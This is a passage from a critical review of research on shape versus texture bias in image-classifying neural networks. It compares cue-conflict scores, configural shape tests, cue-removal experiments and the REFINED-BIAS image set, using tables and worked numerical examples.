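| ResNet-50 | 66.2% | 80.9% | 16.3% | 41.1% |

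The shape could be decoded from AlexNet's last convolutional layer in more than three quarters of the images, but the complete network identified it in fewer than one in five. Shape was easier to decode than texture from every convolutional layer. In the fully connected layers that follow, decoding accuracy fell for shape and rose for texture.

In ResNet-50, shape accuracy fell at the step that averages the final responses over all image positions, probably because averaging discards where each feature occurred. Hermann's team suggests that the classification layers of both networks remove shape information. But the averaging step has no trainable parameters, so the loss there is not a learned preference for texture.

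Decoding shows that a layer contains information, but not that the network uses it. Suppose a layer has two units. Unit $S$ is 1 for a cat's shape and 0 for an elephant's, and unit $T$ is 1 for elephant skin and 0 for cat fur. The network answers "elephant" whenever

$$5T - S > 2$$

The left side is 4 or 5 with elephant skin and 0 or −1 with cat fur, so the answer always follows the texture. A linear classifier could still recover the shape from $S$ without error.

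Another of Hermann's tests shows how much the result depends on the trained classifier. The team labelled each image using the five images that produced the most similar responses. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, this method gave the right shape for only about 12% of images, including those where the neighbours shared both shape and texture. This AlexNet was trained separately, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap from the trained classifier's 77.9%. Most of the shape information in the layer has little effect on which images the network represents as similar.

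The decoding accuracies may also be slightly too high, because each is the highest reached at any point while the classifiers were learning. Repeating the test on an untrained network would show how much of the shape information comes from ImageNet training and how much is carried over from the pixels.

Changing the network is a better test of whether it could use this information. Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) did this in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, using a ResNet-18 trained on photographs from 20 ImageNet classes. Its normalisation layers multiply each filter's responses by one learned number and add another. The researchers retrained only these numbers on stylised images and left the filters unchanged. Shape answers rose from 63 to 130 on 400 cue-conflict images, and texture answers fell from 39 to 13 on the 100 images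 whose texture class was among the network's 20 classes.

Mummadi's team concludes that ordinary CNNs learn shape features but give them little weight. This fits the results well, although rescaling responses in many layers can also change what later filters respond to. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a network has not learned shape features.

### Finding the scrambled object

A high score is also ambiguous, because a network that ignores texture could be using either the overall arrangement of an object's parts or a few small parts that style transfer leaves intact. Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does resistance to style-transfer equal Global Shape Bias?*, tried to distinguish the two.

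They took 2,400 ImageNet photographs and made two scrambled versions of each with the texture-synthesis method of Gatys and colleagues, which keeps local detail but not its arrangement. The task is to pick the odd one out of the three images. For a network, the researchers compared the responses of the final layer. If $F_i$ is the list of responses to image $i$, its average distance from the other two is

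$$D_i = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i}\left(1-\cos(F_i,F_j)\right)$$

The image with the largest $D_i$ counts as the network's choice. If the distance between the scrambled versions is 0.1 and their distances from the photograph are 0.3 and 0.4, the average distances are 0.35 for the photograph and 0.20 and 0.25 for the scrambled versions, so the network correctly chooses the photograph. Random guessing would be correct a third of the time.

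Thirty-two people did the same task. They saw the three images for 800 milliseconds and had another 1.2 seconds to answer. After every ten ordinary trials, they saw two intact photographs, one a mirror image of the other, and one scrambled image. This discouraged them from looking for the intact object.

| Person or network | Odd one out correct | Shape-bias score |
|---|---|---|
| People | 85.5% | 95.9% (2019 study) |
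| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 69.4% | 21.4% |
| ResNet-50, Stylized-ImageNet | 52.6% | 81% (2019 study) |
| Vision transformer, small | 70.9% | 37.7% |
| Vision transformer, base | 54.8% | 43.1% |
| Vision transformer, large | 68.5% | 53.8% |
| Base transformer, DINO | 74.9% | – |
| Base transformer, masked autoencoder | 93.7% | – |

The two rankings differ greatly. The network with stylised training had the highest shape-bias score in the comparison, but its odd-one-out result was almost 17 points below that of the ordinary ResNet-50. Among the three transformers trained with labels, the one with the lowest shape-bias score had the best odd-one-out result. The last two networks have no shape-bias score because they learned without labels and had no classification layer. A masked autoencoder learns by filling in hidden parts of a photograph.

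Wen's team mapped which pixels most affected the stylised networks' output. For a picture of an owl, the output was most sensitive to the eye. A network that recognises owls by their eyes would do well when style transfer changes the feathers, but badly when the scrambled versions contain the same eye somewhere else. The maps cover only a few example images, but they suggest a plausible way to get a high score without using global shape.

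In the odd-one-out test, one of the three images is a real photograph and the other two come from an algorithm, so a network could tell the photograph from the others by small artefacts. This may be why the masked autoencoder, which has to reproduce fine detail, did better than people. The test also uses distances between a network's responses rather than the labels it gives, so it has the same limitation as decoding. A network could represent the scrambled owl quite differently from the intact one and still call both "owl".

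The poor result for stylised training may come partly from the lack of ordinary photographs in the last stage of training. When Wen's team added stylised images to the photographs instead of replacing them, the ResNet-50 scored 73.3%, compared with 69.4% for the standard network. So stylised images don't necessarily make a network less sensitive to arrangement. The gain was small, though, next to that on Stylized-ImageNet, where top-1 accuracy doubled from 26.1% to 52.2%.

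The researchers also trained a ResNet-50 to put scrambled images in separate classes. Its odd-one-out accuracy rose to 98.6%, but its accuracy on Stylized-ImageNet fell from 26.1% to 24.9%. They conclude that sensitivity to global structure and resistance to style transfer are independent. But in their pilot experiment with ten classes, the same kind of training raised accuracy on stylised images from 54.4% to 71.6%, which is evidence against independence. A network trained on scrambled images may also have just learned to detect the scrambling algorithm. The claim of full independence is too strong, but the results show that a large gain on one test can come with no gain on the other.

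### The same pieces in a different order

Doshi and colleagues built a test in which a classifier must identify images correctly, not just respond differently to them. The two images in each pair contain the same 16 square pieces, arranged to show, for example, a wolf in one and an elephant in the other.

The images came from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, estimating at each step which noise to remove. Doshi's team obtained two estimates per step, one for the current picture with a prompt for a wolf and one for the same picture with its pieces rearranged and a prompt for an elephant. They moved the pieces of the second estimate back to their original places, added the two estimates and used the result for the next step. The finished pieces therefore form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other.

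The set has 72 pairs from nine animal categories. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are 1 when the network names the first and second image of pair $i$ correctly, and 0 otherwise, the configural shape score is

$$\text{CSS} = \frac{1}{72}\sum_{i=1}^{72} a_i b_i$$

A network that ignores arrangement would give both images the same answer, so it could never get both right and would score zero. Random guessing would score 1/81, or about 1.2%. This score rises only if the network gives more correct answers, whereas the shape-bias score can rise just because texture answers fall.

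| Network | Training | Both images correct | Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet labels | 5.5% | 61.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet labels | 16.7% | – |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet labels | 23.6% | 76.4% |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14 | Photographs without labels | 61.1% | 84.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | Images with captions | 77.8% | 75.0% |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 differ by only five pairs, too few to rank them with confidence. ViT-B/16 and SigLIP differ by 39 pairs, although they have similar designs and almost the same accuracy on ImageNet. People also did the task, and the best networks came close to their level.

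Across all 86 networks, this score had a correlation of 0.64 with the shape-bias score adjusted for accuracy on shape, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The ordinary shape-bias ratio may well agree less closely with this score.

The link between the shape-bias score and the configural score nearly disappeared within groups of related networks. Stylised training, adversarial training and a method that keeps only the strongest responses in each layer all raised the shape-bias score considerably, but none raised the configural score much. This is the best evidence that researchers can raise a network's shape-bias score without improving its use of global arrangement.

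The anagrams look like paintings in black on a grey background, so a CNN trained on photographs might fail because it can't recognise a painted wolf at all, and SigLIP might succeed because it has seen many paintings. The networks' internal responses make this less likely to be the whole explanation. In ResNet-50, responses to two images made from the same pieces stayed more alike than responses to two images of the same animal, right up to the last layer. In EVA-CLIP, a large transformer that also scored 77.8%, sharing the same pieces no longer made any difference by the last layers.

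Another possible shortcut is the edge where two pieces meet, because each arrangement creates new local patterns there. As evidence against this, Doshi's team cites the BagNets, which use only small patches and scored between 1.4% and 5.5%. This rules out shortcuts that fit within 33 pixels. But each piece is 64 pixels wide, so a network could still use a larger pattern across one join without using the whole animal.

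The researchers also restricted which patches DINOv2 could compare in one of its middle layers. When it could compare only patches within two patches of each other, the configural score fell sharply. When it could compare only patches farther apart, the score hardly changed. Two patches are 28 pixels, less than half the width of a puzzle piece, so the longer comparisons still include some over fairly short distances. The experiment shows that the network has to combine separate regions, but not that it needs the complete outline.

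### Distorted images and object detection

The shape-bias score might predict something useful even if it doesn't measure global shape. Geirhos and colleagues reported two practical benefits of stylised training and attributed both to shape.

The researchers tested the networks' robustness on photographs with added noise, lower contrast and other distortions that were not in the training data. The ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet did better than the one trained on ordinary images on almost all of these distortions, and often came close to human accuracy. On ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, training on both ordinary and stylised images reduced the overall error from 76.7 to 69.3 and improved results on 13 of the 15 kinds. The researchers' explanation is that noise, rain and snow disturb an object's texture more than its shape.

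The exception was blurred images, on which the stylised network did worse than the ordinary one. This explanation does not easily account for that result, because blur removes fine detail but leaves the overall outline mostly intact, which should have given an advantage to a network that relied on global shape. Geirhos and colleagues suggest that the network learned to depend on sharp edges because the paintings contained them.

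The other benefit was in object detection, in which a program has to draw a box around each object and name it. The researchers used their networks as the image-processing part of a standard detector and tested it on the Pascal VOC 2007 images. The measure, mAP50, counts a box as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

| Training images | Detection (mAP50) |
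|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 70.6 |
| Both | 74.0 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 75.1 |

Geirhos and colleagues argue that shape should help here because the boxes follow the outlines of objects. But the network trained only on stylised images, with a shape-bias score of 81%, was no better than the ordinary one. Both networks that improved had trained on stylised images and ordinary photographs. The benefit seems to come from this mixture, though the network trained only on stylised images may also have lost useful features when its accuracy on photographs fell.

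### Is it the shape or the variety?

Training on stylised images makes texture unreliable, but it also shows the network a far greater variety of colours and surfaces. Mummadi and colleagues separated these two effects by training on edge maps, in which a separate network had drawn the contours of each photograph. Edge maps remove texture without adding new styles.

The team made several training sets from the same 20 classes, trained a ResNet-18 on each, and then trained each network further with ordinary photographs included. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on clean images, so differences in clean accuracy can't explain the results. The table shows how the networks classified 100 cue-conflict images and their average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. The score is calculated from the two columns before it.

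| Training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Score | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 11 | 39 | 22% | 64.7% |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 94% | 77.6% |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 75% | 62.0% |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 90% | 71.8% |
| Edge maps, then stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 93% | 71.6% |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 63% | 79.0% |

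Compared with training on photographs alone, training on edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but made the network slightly less robust. The most robust network was trained on a blend of stylised edges and photographs, and it gave fewer shape answers than every other network except the one trained on photographs alone. Mummadi's team concludes that the variety of styles causes the robustness and that the shape bias is a by-product. They found the same pattern with 200 classes and with other architectures.

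The claim that edge maps produce a stronger shape bias than stylised photographs depends on the measure. The edge-map network gave more shape answers, 46 compared with 34, but the usual ratio is higher for the stylised-photograph network because it gave almost no texture answers. The main conclusion holds on either measure. Across the six networks, the correlation with accuracy on corrupted images is −0.04 for shape answers and about 0.4 for the ratio, which is weak evidence of a link with so few networks.

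A further test suggests that the edge-map network did rely more on arrangement. The team cut photographs into a 4 × 4 grid and shuffled the pieces, which should lower accuracy more for a network that uses global shape. When all the networks were also trained with randomised feature statistics, accuracy fell to 28.4% for the edge-map network, 35.6% for the stylised one and 41.9% for the ordinary one.

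The experiment shows that a network can give more shape answers without becoming more robust. Shape may still be useful under noise. Noise breaks up thin edges and adds false ones, so a network that has learned shape from clean line drawings may be especially vulnerable. Another way of representing shape might be more robust.

In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) tested the link between shape bias and generalization on a larger scale, using 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. Among the networks without adversarial training, the shape-bias score did not correlate significantly with robustness to corruptions, but it correlated moderately with accuracy on sketches, cartoons and stylised images. Part of that correlation is circular, since a network trained on Stylized-ImageNet will do well on stylised test images.

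The adversarially trained networks followed a different curve, with resistance to adversarial attacks peaking at a score of about 50%. These networks differed from one another only in the type and strength of the attack used in training, so the curve may reflect those settings rather than any benefit from balancing shape and texture.

Doshi's configural score correlated more strongly with robustness to noise (0.81) than the shape-bias score did (0.62). The difference was larger for the tendency to classify by the object rather than its background (0.76 versus 0.32). However, the networks with the highest configural scores include large, recent models trained on far more images, which could make them more robust regardless of how they use shape.

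### Why studies of accuracy disagree

The title of Geirhos and colleagues' 2019 paper also claims that increasing shape bias improves accuracy. Later studies with the same images have found both positive and negative relationships between the score and ImageNet accuracy.

Gavrikov and Keuper found that accuracy fell steadily as the score rose across their 48 ResNet-50s, with no major exceptions. Kim and colleagues found a negative relationship between score and accuracy when only the training varied, and a positive one when only the architecture varied.

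An invented example shows how both can be true at once. Let $q$ stand for the quality of the architecture and $t$ for how strongly the training hides texture, each with the value 0, 1 or 2. Suppose that, in percent,

$$\text{accuracy} = 70 + 5q - 4t \qquad \text{score} = 20 + 4q + 15t$$

A better architecture raises both numbers, whereas hiding texture raises the score but lowers accuracy. Each cell in the table gives accuracy first and then the score:

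| Architecture | Ordinary training | Some texture hidden | Much texture hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70%, 20% | 66%, 35% | 62%, 50% |
| Medium | 75%, 24% | 71%, 39% | 67%, 54% |
| Strong | 80%, 28% | 76%, 43% | 72%, 58% |

Along every row, accuracy falls as the score rises. Down every column, the two rise together. If a study mixes both kinds of variation, and the better architectures don't systematically get different training, the covariance is

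$$\text{Cov}(\text{accuracy},\text{score}) = 20\,\text{Var}(q) - 60\,\text{Var}(t)$$

Across all nine networks, the correlation is −0.40. It would turn positive if the variance in architecture were more than three times the variance in training. Two research teams could therefore reach opposite conclusions by testing different networks, even if neither made a mistake.

Hermann's results include both patterns. The series of augmentations corresponds to a row of the table, and the comparison of 16 architectures corresponds to a column.

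The example produces the reversal without any measurement error, so the reversal alone is not evidence against the original images, although Kim and colleagues treat it as such. The other faults they found in those images are better arguments.

Neither correlation shows whether using shape more would make a given network more accurate. A bias towards shape can lower accuracy. In *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020), a ResNet-18 biased towards shape reached a top-5 accuracy of 73.9% on 200 ImageNet classes, compared with 88.2% for an ordinary one. A network biased towards texture recognised brain coral by its pattern but could fail on trolleybuses, whose sides may carry any advertisement.

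The same grouping effect may explain Doshi's results. Across 86 very different networks, the shape-bias and configural scores rise together, probably in part because newer designs and larger training sets improve both. When the design is fixed and only the training is changed to suppress texture, the shape-bias score rises but the configural score barely changes.

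## Measuring by removing cues or presenting them separately

Cue-conflict images show which cue a classifier follows when shape and texture indicate different classes. In ordinary photographs, both cues nearly always indicate the same class, as when a cat has a cat's outline and a cat's fur. Two newer methods therefore measure reliance on shape and texture without putting them in conflict. Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy fell. Kim and colleagues made separate images of pure shape and pure texture. Both teams concluded that CNNs depend less on texture than the original test suggests. A third team repeated Burgert and colleagues' method with different image changes and reached the opposite conclusion.

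### Preference and reliance

Burgert and colleagues distinguish a network's preference for a cue, which cue-conflict images reveal, from its reliance on the cue, which is how much worse the network performs when the cue is removed. A network can prefer texture in every conflict without relying on it. Suppose the shape of a cat gives a network 2 units of evidence for "cat", the fur gives 3, and the network needs 1 unit to name the animal. For a cat with elephant skin, the skin gives 3 units for "elephant" and the shape gives 2 for "cat", so the network answers "elephant". The same happens in every conflict, so the shape-bias score is 0%. But if the fur is removed from an ordinary photograph of a cat, the shape still gives 2 units, and the network still answers "cat".

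Removing shape doesn't cause an error either, because 3 units of texture remain. If the network needs 2.5 units instead of 1, it fails without texture but still succeeds without shape. The conflict test gives a score of 0% in both cases, so it can't distinguish a network that can classify images without texture from one that can't.

Some researchers now distinguish a shift of preference toward shape from a strict reduction in reliance on texture. *The Shape of Events* (2026), a study of networks trained to imitate a model of edge-like images, found that these networks gave more shape answers on cue-conflict images, and it describes this only as a shift of preference.

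### Shuffling, smoothing and greyscale

Burgert and colleagues used 800 ImageNet photographs, 50 for each of 16 everyday categories. They made four altered versions of each:

| Change | How it works | Intended to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse shuffling | Cuts the image into a 3 × 3 grid and rearranges the pieces | Global shape |
| Fine shuffling | Does the same with a 6 × 6 grid | Local shape |
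| Bilateral filtering | Smooths small variations in colour | Texture |
| Greyscale | Removes colour | Colour |

The pieces are about 75 pixels wide in the coarse version and 37 in the fine one. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbours, giving less weight to those with a very different colour. It therefore blurs faint variations in a cat's fur but keeps the strong edge between the cat and a bright wall.

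To check these changes, the team measured how much texture and shape each one left. The texture measure averages two quantities, the variation in brightness within small windows and the share of the image's energy in fine detail. The shape measure also averages two, both of which compare the edges in the altered image with those at the same positions in the original. An unaltered image scores 100% on each measure:

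| Change | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filtering | 52% | 80% |
| Gaussian blur | 35% | 66% |
| Fine shuffling | 100% | 18% |

Gaussian blur averages neighbouring pixels whatever their colour, so it removes more texture but also more of the contours. The team chose bilateral filtering for the main experiment because it offered the best compromise.

The figures for shuffling are weaker evidence than they seem. The texture measure cannot exceed 100%, so it would not show any fine detail added by the new edges between pieces. The shape measure depends on position, so it counts an ear as lost even if the ear moves intact to another part of the image. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that moving a whole picture sideways by five pixels sharply lowers the same shape measures,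 even though this does not remove the object's shape.

### What people and networks could still recognise

Twenty people and twelve networks classified the images. Each person saw only one version of each photograph, for 200 milliseconds. For the networks, Burgert and colleagues added up the probabilities within each category and accepted an answer only if the total was above 50%. The table shows the accuracy on each altered version as a percentage of accuracy on the original photographs:

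| | Coarse shuffling | Fine shuffling | Smoothing | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXt | 93.8% | 60.6% | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| EfficientNet | 87.0% | 24.0% | 89.2% | 98.7% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 92.6% | 42.3% | 89.7% | 95.7% |
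| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| ConvMixer | 92.0% | 43.7% | 81.5% | 89.1% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| DeiT, a transformer | 93.8% | 73.0% | 92.6% | 96.9% |
| Swin, a transformer | 92.4% | 71.3% | 90.6% | 94.1% |
| CLIP with a transformer | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine surface detail, but only 28% after fine shuffling. People also found fine shuffling the hardest, though they kept 76% of their accuracy. CLIP came closest to people in every condition except greyscale, where EfficientNet was slightly closer. Burgert and colleagues conclude from these results that CNNs are not inherently biased towards texture, but depend mainly on local shape.

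The 50% rule makes the networks look somewhat more fragile than they are. A damaged photograph can lower a network's confidence without changing its answer, and people did not have to be confident. When the team took the most probable category instead, the standard ResNet-50 kept 36% after fine shuffling and 84% after smoothing. The gap between the two conditions was almost as large as under the 50% rule.

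The modern training recipe raised the accuracy that ResNet-50 kept after fine shuffling from 28% to 62%. The team suggests that stronger augmentation and longer training led the network to use a wider range of features. A more specific possible explanation is the recipe's use of CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training photograph into another. A network trained this way has already seen many images with straight joins and parts that don't belong together.

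The paper's training details fit this explanation. Excluding CLIP, the seven networks trained with CutMix kept between 44% and 73% after fine shuffling, and the four trained without it kept between 22% and 42%. The groups also differ in other ways, since three of the seven are transformers. But *Hardwiring ViT Patch Selectivity into CNNs using Patch Mixing* compares otherwise similar networks trained with and without patches from other images pasted into the training photographs, and reports that the patches made CNNs more resistant to shuffling. The modern ResNet-50 may therefore cope better with cut-up images without depending any less on local shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that similarities between the training augmentations and the test changes may affect the results.

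The method also works on images without everyday objects, for which cue-conflict images are hard to make. ResNet-50s trained on medical images relied most on colour, and those trained on satellite images relied more on texture than networks trained on everyday photographs did.

### What fine shuffling destroys

The conclusion about local shape depends almost entirely on fine shuffling, which removes much more than local shape. Fine shuffling also destroys the global arrangement at least as thoroughly as coarse shuffling does, mixes pieces of the object with pieces of the background, and cuts through the texture.

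BagNet-33 classifies images from 33 × 33-pixel patches and ignores where they are. A new calculation from the sizes of the shuffled pieces shows that about 44% of all the squares of this size in a 224 × 224 photograph lie within a single piece after coarse shuffling. After fine shuffling, less than 3% do, and joins cut through the rest. Fine shuffling would therefore disrupt a network that used only 33-pixel patches, whether those patches contained beaks or feathers. Texture probably suffers less than contours do, because two pieces of the same fur still look like fur when they meet at a join. But a large loss of accuracy after shuffling doesn't show that the lost information was shape.

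The joins themselves also do damage. Burgert and colleagues tested this by copying a strip two pixels wide along each join of a shuffled image and laying the strips over the intact photograph. The object stayed in one piece but had a grid of false edges across it. These are the accuracies kept with an 8 × 8 grid:

| Network | Grid lines only | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 54.0% | 6.9% |
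| ResNet-50, modern training | 55.4% | 34.4% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 91.1% | 34.7% |

The team correctly concludes that false edges alone can't explain the effect of shuffling. But in the standard ResNet-50, which had the most striking result, the lines alone caused about half of the loss. They explain much less of it in ConvNeXtV2. The lines also interrupt real contours a little, so part of their effect may come from a loss of shape.

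Coarse shuffling leaves larger pieces, so it is a better test of global shape. Eleven of the twelve networks lost more accuracy from smoothing than from coarse shuffling, while EfficientNet lost less. People lost slightly more from coarse shuffling. If anything, these figures support the 2019 hypothesis of Geirhos and colleagues that textures matter more to CNNs than global shapes, although the title of Burgert's paper suggests otherwise. However, several of the differences are only one or two percentage points, and the two changes may not be equally severe.

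### What smoothing leaves behind

By the team's own measure, bilateral filtering leaves about half of the texture. It removes the fine grain of a surface but preserves strong edges, so textures made of strong edges, such as a zebra's stripes or a leopard's spots, are likely to survive. A network could still use them, and its correct answers would count as evidence that it didn't need texture.

Kayyam raises this objection to both halves of the method, since neither cue disappears fully and the remaining information makes the results hard to interpret. One cue may also be removed more completely than the other. In the earlier example, shape gave 2 units of evidence and texture 3. Suppose the network now needs slightly more than 3 units, smoothing removes half of the texture, and shuffling removes all of the shape. The network succeeds on the smoothed image, where 3.5 units remain, and fails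 on the shuffled one, where 3 remain. It therefore appears to depend only on shape, although it gets more evidence from texture. If smoothing had removed all the texture, only 2 units would have remained and the network would have failed on both images.

Kayyam also points out that removing shape while keeping texture is harder than the reverse, because any region a texture covers has a shape. In the simple images of striped squares and dotted circles, where the experimenter could remove either cue almost completely, networks did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Those images may favour texture for other reasons, but the result shows that removing cues doesn't always make networks look dependent on shape.

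Burgert and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that features are continuous and depend on one another, and that their changes to images reduce a cue without eliminating it and can introduce artefacts such as blocks. They also note that brief exposures and a small set of categories may not reflect how people normally see.

Their choice of photographs is a further problem. For most categories, they took the images that a ResNet-50 had classified with the greatest confidence, and added others by hand for airplane, knife and oven, where too few qualified. An image that a network classifies very confidently probably contains plenty of evidence, often from several cues. It can lose one cue and still be easy to recognise, just as the network in the first example could lose 3 of its 5 units. The selection therefore makes reliance on any single cue look smaller than it would be on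 difficult photographs.

A test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes gives some indication of the size of this effect. ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy after smoothing, compared with 80% on the selected images, and 24% after fine shuffling. Part of the difference comes from the task, because telling two breeds of dog apart may require details of the coat that aren't needed to answer "dog". Fine shuffling still did more damage than smoothing, both on average and in 88% of the individual classes. The classes that depended unusually little on local shape included zebra, corn, guacamole and stone wall, as one would expect if the test measures reliance on local shape.

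These results show that CNNs depend heavily on how an image is arranged over distances of a few dozen pixels, and that many photographs remain recognisable without their finest surface detail. They don't show that CNNs depend more on shape than on texture. *Position* argues that researchers often mistake sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of global shape. Burgert and colleagues avoid this mistake by saying explicitly that they mean local shape. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether a network that recognises an eye or a patch of whiskers is using shape.

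### Comparing equal amounts of damage

Part of the problem is that the strengths of a shuffle and a blur can't be measured in the same unit. A loss of 72% after shuffling and 20% after blurring could mean that the network depends more on the cue that shuffling removes, or that shuffling destroyed more of the image. Jiang and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by measuring how much each change reduces the differences between categories.

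They described every image by a long list of numbers recording how strong the patterns of different sizes and orientations are in each region. These numbers come from a fixed formula and not from a trained network. The researchers then found the combinations of numbers that best separate the 16 categories in the unaltered images. Let $S_B$ be the spread between the category averages and $S_W$ the spread of the images within their categories. The separability of the categories is

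$$J = \frac{S_B}{S_W}$$

and the damage done by a change is the share of it that is lost:

$$\text{SDI} = 1 - \frac{J_{\text{changed}}}{J_{\text{clean}}}$$

SDI stands for Semantic Degradation Index. Suppose the clean images have spreads of $S_B = 600$ and $S_W = 200$, so $J = 3$. If blurring lowers $S_B$ to 300, $J$ falls to 1.5 and the damage is 0.5. If distorting the shapes instead changes $S_B$ to 450 and $S_W$ to 300, $J$ is again 1.5. By this measure the two changes do equal damage, so it is fair to compare the accuracy that remains after each.

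Jiang and colleagues used Gaussian blur to weaken texture. To weaken shape, they replaced shuffling with grid distortion, which bends the image like a rubber sheet and creates no joins. They varied the strength of both and tested five CNNs. Wherever the damage was comparable, all five lost more accuracy from blurring than from distortion. The researchers conclude that these networks depend more on texture than on shape.

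The matching contributed to the reversal, but changing the tools was enough to produce it for most of the networks. In a comparison of one blur with one distortion before any matching, ResNet-50 kept 64% of its accuracy after the blur and 72% after the distortion, and three of the other four CNNs showed the same order. Bending an image of a cat leaves its ears, eyes and legs recognisable and in roughly the right places, whereas fine shuffling cuts them up. Blurring removes more texture than bilateral filtering does, but it also softens the contours.

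The damage index also has weaknesses. The researchers fitted the combinations of numbers to the same 800 clean images they used to measure clean separability. With up to 512 numbers per image, the categories will look well separated partly by chance, and almost any change will then seem to bring them closer. The same blur could also score as more or less harmful if the images were described differently. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the changes, networks, images and features they used, and that SDI does not guarantee a clean separation of shape from texture.

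Their study nevertheless seriously weakens the claim that ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture, because the same general method gives either answer depending on how the experimenter weakens each cue. A more convincing test would change each cue in several ways, at several strengths, and check whether the ranking of the two cues stays the same. The transformers in this study were less sensitive to how the cues were weakened, keeping on average 84% of their accuracy under both the blur and the distortion.

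### Pure shape and pure texture

If shape and texture were the only cues, removing one completely would be the same as showing the other alone. Kim and colleagues showed each cue alone in REFINED-BIAS, an image set with 20 categories. Ten categories, such as clock and hourglass, have a distinctive shape and appear only as shape images. The other ten, such as strawberry, cheetah and brain coral, have a distinctive surface and appear only as texture images. Each category has 300 images, for a total of 6,000, made from ImageNet photographs and pictures from the web.

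To make a shape image, a program first finds the object in the photograph and blurs the area inside its outline to weaken the texture. It then draws the remaining contours as white lines on black. These include inner contours, so "shape" here covers both global and local shape. For a texture image, the program cuts patches of four different sizes from inside the object, avoiding its edges, and rearranges them so that no grid is visible. The researchers discarded failed images by hand. When they repeated the main comparison without this step, the conclusions stayed the same.

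The images are much easier for people to recognise than the original cue-conflict set. In a survey, 66 people named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly, compared with 78% and 42% on the original set. They always did the shape task first, but eleven others who did the tasks in reverse order got similar results.

CNNs trained on ImageNet named 46% of the shapes and 63% of the textures when choosing among all their labels. People did better on the shapes, and CNNs on the textures. This difference does not by itself show the texture bias reported earlier, because the CNN average includes three BagNets, which can hardly use shape at all. An ordinary ResNet-50 was about equally good at both.

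### ResNet-50s with different training

Kim and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with versions trained in other ways. They scored each network with the two rank-based sensitivities, which approach 1 when the correct label is nearly always ranked first. The table shows seven of the networks. Shape preference is the shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities, calculated here from the published values. The last column gives the shape-bias score on the original 16-category cue-conflict set.

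| Training | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference | Original score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.56 | 0.57 | 50% | 22% |
| Mixed images (recipe A1) | 0.83 | 0.67 | 55% | 21% |
| Distorted textures (PRIME) | 0.80 | 0.53 | 60% | 34% |
| ImageNet and Stylized-ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 59% | 37% |
| The same, then ImageNet again | 0.68 | 0.54 | 56% | 23% |
| Without labels (SimCLR v2) | 0.59 | 0.43 | 58% | 25% |
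| Adversarial, with the largest changes | 0.43 | 0.50 | 46% | 74% |

The network trained on stylised and ordinary photographs, and then on ordinary ones again, shows the difference between preference and recognition. Geirhos and colleagues had reported its accuracy but not its shape-bias score. The last round of training brought that score back to 23%, almost the same as an ordinary ResNet-50's, yet the network still recognised the shape images clearly better than the ordinary one did. It had kept some of what it learned about shape but went back to following texture when the two cues conflicted.

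The mixed-image network improved on both cues, but its score of 21% on the original set does not show this. The new preference measure has the same weakness as the old score. For example, SimCLR's shape preference rose from 50% to 58% mainly because it became worse at recognising textures.

The results on the original set and the new images differ most for adversarial training. The version in the table was trained to resist the largest pixel changes of its type, and its score of 74% on the original set would make it strongly shape-biased. On the new images, it was worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 at recognising both shapes and textures, and slightly better at textures than at shapes. Both results can be correct, because a network that ignores fine texture may follow the shape in a conflict by default without being good at recognising white lines on black. A high score on the original set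 is then evidence about which cue the network follows in a conflict, and the new sensitivities are evidence about how well it recognises each cue alone.

Kim and colleagues maintain that their method still measures preference, and does so more precisely because a failure to recognise a competing signal can't distort it. This stretches the meaning of "preference", because without a conflict the network has nothing to choose between. In the example with 2 units of shape, 3 of texture and a requirement of 1, the network would name every shape image and every texture image. Its shape preference would be 50%, although it would classify every cue-conflict image by texture.

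### Different categories for each cue

Using different categories for the two cues makes both easy to recognise, but it again confounds cue with category. Shape sensitivity is measured on categories such as clocks and hourglasses, and texture sensitivity on categories such as strawberries and cheetahs. A network that scores higher on the second group may be better at recognising textures, or it may have learned those ten categories better for some other reason.

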